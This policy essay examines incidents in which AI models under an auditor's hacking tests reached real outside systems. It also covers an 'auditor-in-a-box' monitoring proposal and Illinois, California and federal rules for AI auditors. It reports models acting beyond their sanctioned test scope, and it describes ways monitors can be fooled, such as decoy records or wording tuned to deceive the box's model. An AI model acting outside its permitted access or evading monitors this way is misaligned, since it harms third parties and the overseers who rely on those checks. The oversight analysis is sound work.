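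Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional. In the scenario it discusses most fully, the name of an invented target company matched a real website. Irregular delayed its account until the customers concerned had made their own statements. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the third parties. Irregular does state in its account that it made sure the affected parties were notified, but it gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long those parties waited.

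There is less public information about the other developers. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that OpenAI acknowledged an incident and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in another. The article gives no date for when either company notified the business its model had entered. Irregular declined to say whether the same problem had affected other clients. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told any regulator.

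Three competing developers had used the same auditor, Irregular, and run into the same fault. Each could search its own records, but only Irregular could see all of them, and it had its clients' confidentiality and its own reputation to protect. A body that received notices from every auditor could have asked on 27 July which other developers used that test environment. The published accounts don't show that this would have produced a faster warning, because Irregular may have contacted the others immediately, but the affected companies would not have had to rely on it to do so.

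Advance notice of the tests might have prevented the incidents, depending on the questions on the form. If one question had been whether the machines could reach the internet, both companies would presumably have answered "no", because they believed that. A better question would have been who had tried to connect, and when. Irregular now plans to agree with its customers on a written description of each test, including the assumptions behind it.

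An overseer that received every log would have been no better off than Anthropic. Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. It also points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security firm TrustedSec, was unimpressed and told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". An automatic alert whenever a test contacted an outside address would have given an overseer much less to read.

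The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unsanctioned activity by models in its own tests that summer. According to The Record, it named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. A spokesperson said it had also notified the people and platforms affected. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, so the fault was different, but its report shows that an evaluator can disclose these details. Irregular had customers to consider, which may be one reason it disclosed less.

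### A box that answers only agreed questions

A 2026 proposal called auditor-in-a-box would limit what a monitor can look for. A developer would give its records to a sealed computer program that answers only questions both sides have approved, instead of trusting an auditor with the records.

The auditor and the developer first write and sign a plan that specifies the data that goes in, the exact instructions the program will follow and the answers it may release. The program uses a language model that anyone can download and examine. It runs in a protected part of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment, whose contents the owner of the machine can't read. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the program, so either side can check that nobody has replaced it. The developer then encrypts its records so that only that environment can read them.

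Suppose the auditor wants to know every week whether the developer has trained a model on its chains of thought. The box reads the training records and releases a yes or a no. The auditor never sees the records, and the developer can't change the question without the auditor's signature.

The same method could protect users. Some business customers insist that a developer delete their conversations immediately, which makes it hard to notice a dangerous request spread over several messages. With the box, the developer could keep the conversations in an encrypted form it can't read. The customer and the developer would agree in advance on which topics questions about the conversations could cover. The box would then accept a question about biological weapons but reject one about political opinions.

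The box is a stronger check than notice on questions outside the plan, because it can in effect veto them. If the developer asked about politics, an overseer under a two-part rule could only complain. The box also allows a kind of appeal. If it wrongly flags a conversation, the accused party can correct an error in the data or propose a second question whose answer would clear them.

Even short answers can compromise privacy if there are many of them. Each yes or no can halve the number of people the answers might refer to, so 20 well-chosen questions could in principle identify one person among about a million (2²⁰). A plan that allows unlimited questions about users could therefore reveal much more than its authors expect. Somebody has to limit the number of questions and consider what they could reveal together.

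The box also can't show that nothing is happening elsewhere. A developer could send it one set of training records and keep another on a different server. The proposal therefore has a human auditor return regularly, with wide access, to check that the box is still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. That auditor does much of what an informed overseer would do.

Requiring two signatures makes it difficult to hide checks from the developer, because the developer has seen the questions. The developer can also practise on its own copy of the language model until it finds wording that fools the model. The proposal's defences include choosing at random between several models and letting each side add a secret filter. The two sides might also approve a type of question and let the auditor choose the exact one later, like agreeing to an inspection without knowing the date.

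Only a prototype exists so far, and its designers admit it isn't secure. Anyone can log in as both parties, and nobody with a real reason to cheat has tried to break it. The protected processors also have known weaknesses.

Even a secure box would not replace an informed overseer, because it can't check whether the plan the two sides agreed on is sensible. Anthropic and Irregular could have signed a plan under which the box checked only whether a model had found the hidden information in the test. The box would have reported that correctly every time, without reporting that the model was in somebody else's database. An overseer would still have to read the plan and ask what it left out, but could spend less time worrying about whether the monitor had followed it.

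### What the law requires of auditors

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Both houses passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the earliest start of the audit duty.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published plan for managing catastrophic risks and met the Act's related reporting duties. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor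 that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may restrict the notes it takes, forbid it to copy documents, or require it to read everything on the premises. Members of Congress complained about similar conditions in their surveillance briefings. An expert auditor would cope better than Senator Rockefeller did, but could still struggle to compare this year's records with last year's from memory.

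Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain them as far as it safely can.

Under the audit provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor can describe serious departures from the rules and recommend improvements, but it can't block a model, a test or a monitoring programme. The provisions also don't require the auditor to tell anybody before it monitors covertly. This may matter little at first, because an auditor could do much of its work by reading documents and interviewing staff. It would matter more if Illinois ever required something like level 3 or 4.

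California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. It became law on 9 September 2026 under a title that refers to the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill changed before it passed, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for audits under state laws. A March 2026 version also included bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and gave the agency the job of handling reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

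Neither description gives auditors the power to block anything. A public office that takes complaints about auditors would be useful when an auditor does the monitoring, since an employee who thought the auditor was reading too much could complain there. However, an auditor that told a second auditor about a covert check might break the ban on unauthorised disclosure, unless the law or the contract permitted the notice. Any duty to notify an overseer should therefore state that the notice is an authorised disclosure.

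The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding than either state's law because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court could enforce a power to block tests under the accord, so an auditor could stop a test only while the company allowed it to. The board committee could receive notice of covert checks on models or staff, but an auditor that suspected the company's leaders would need to tell someone outside the company.
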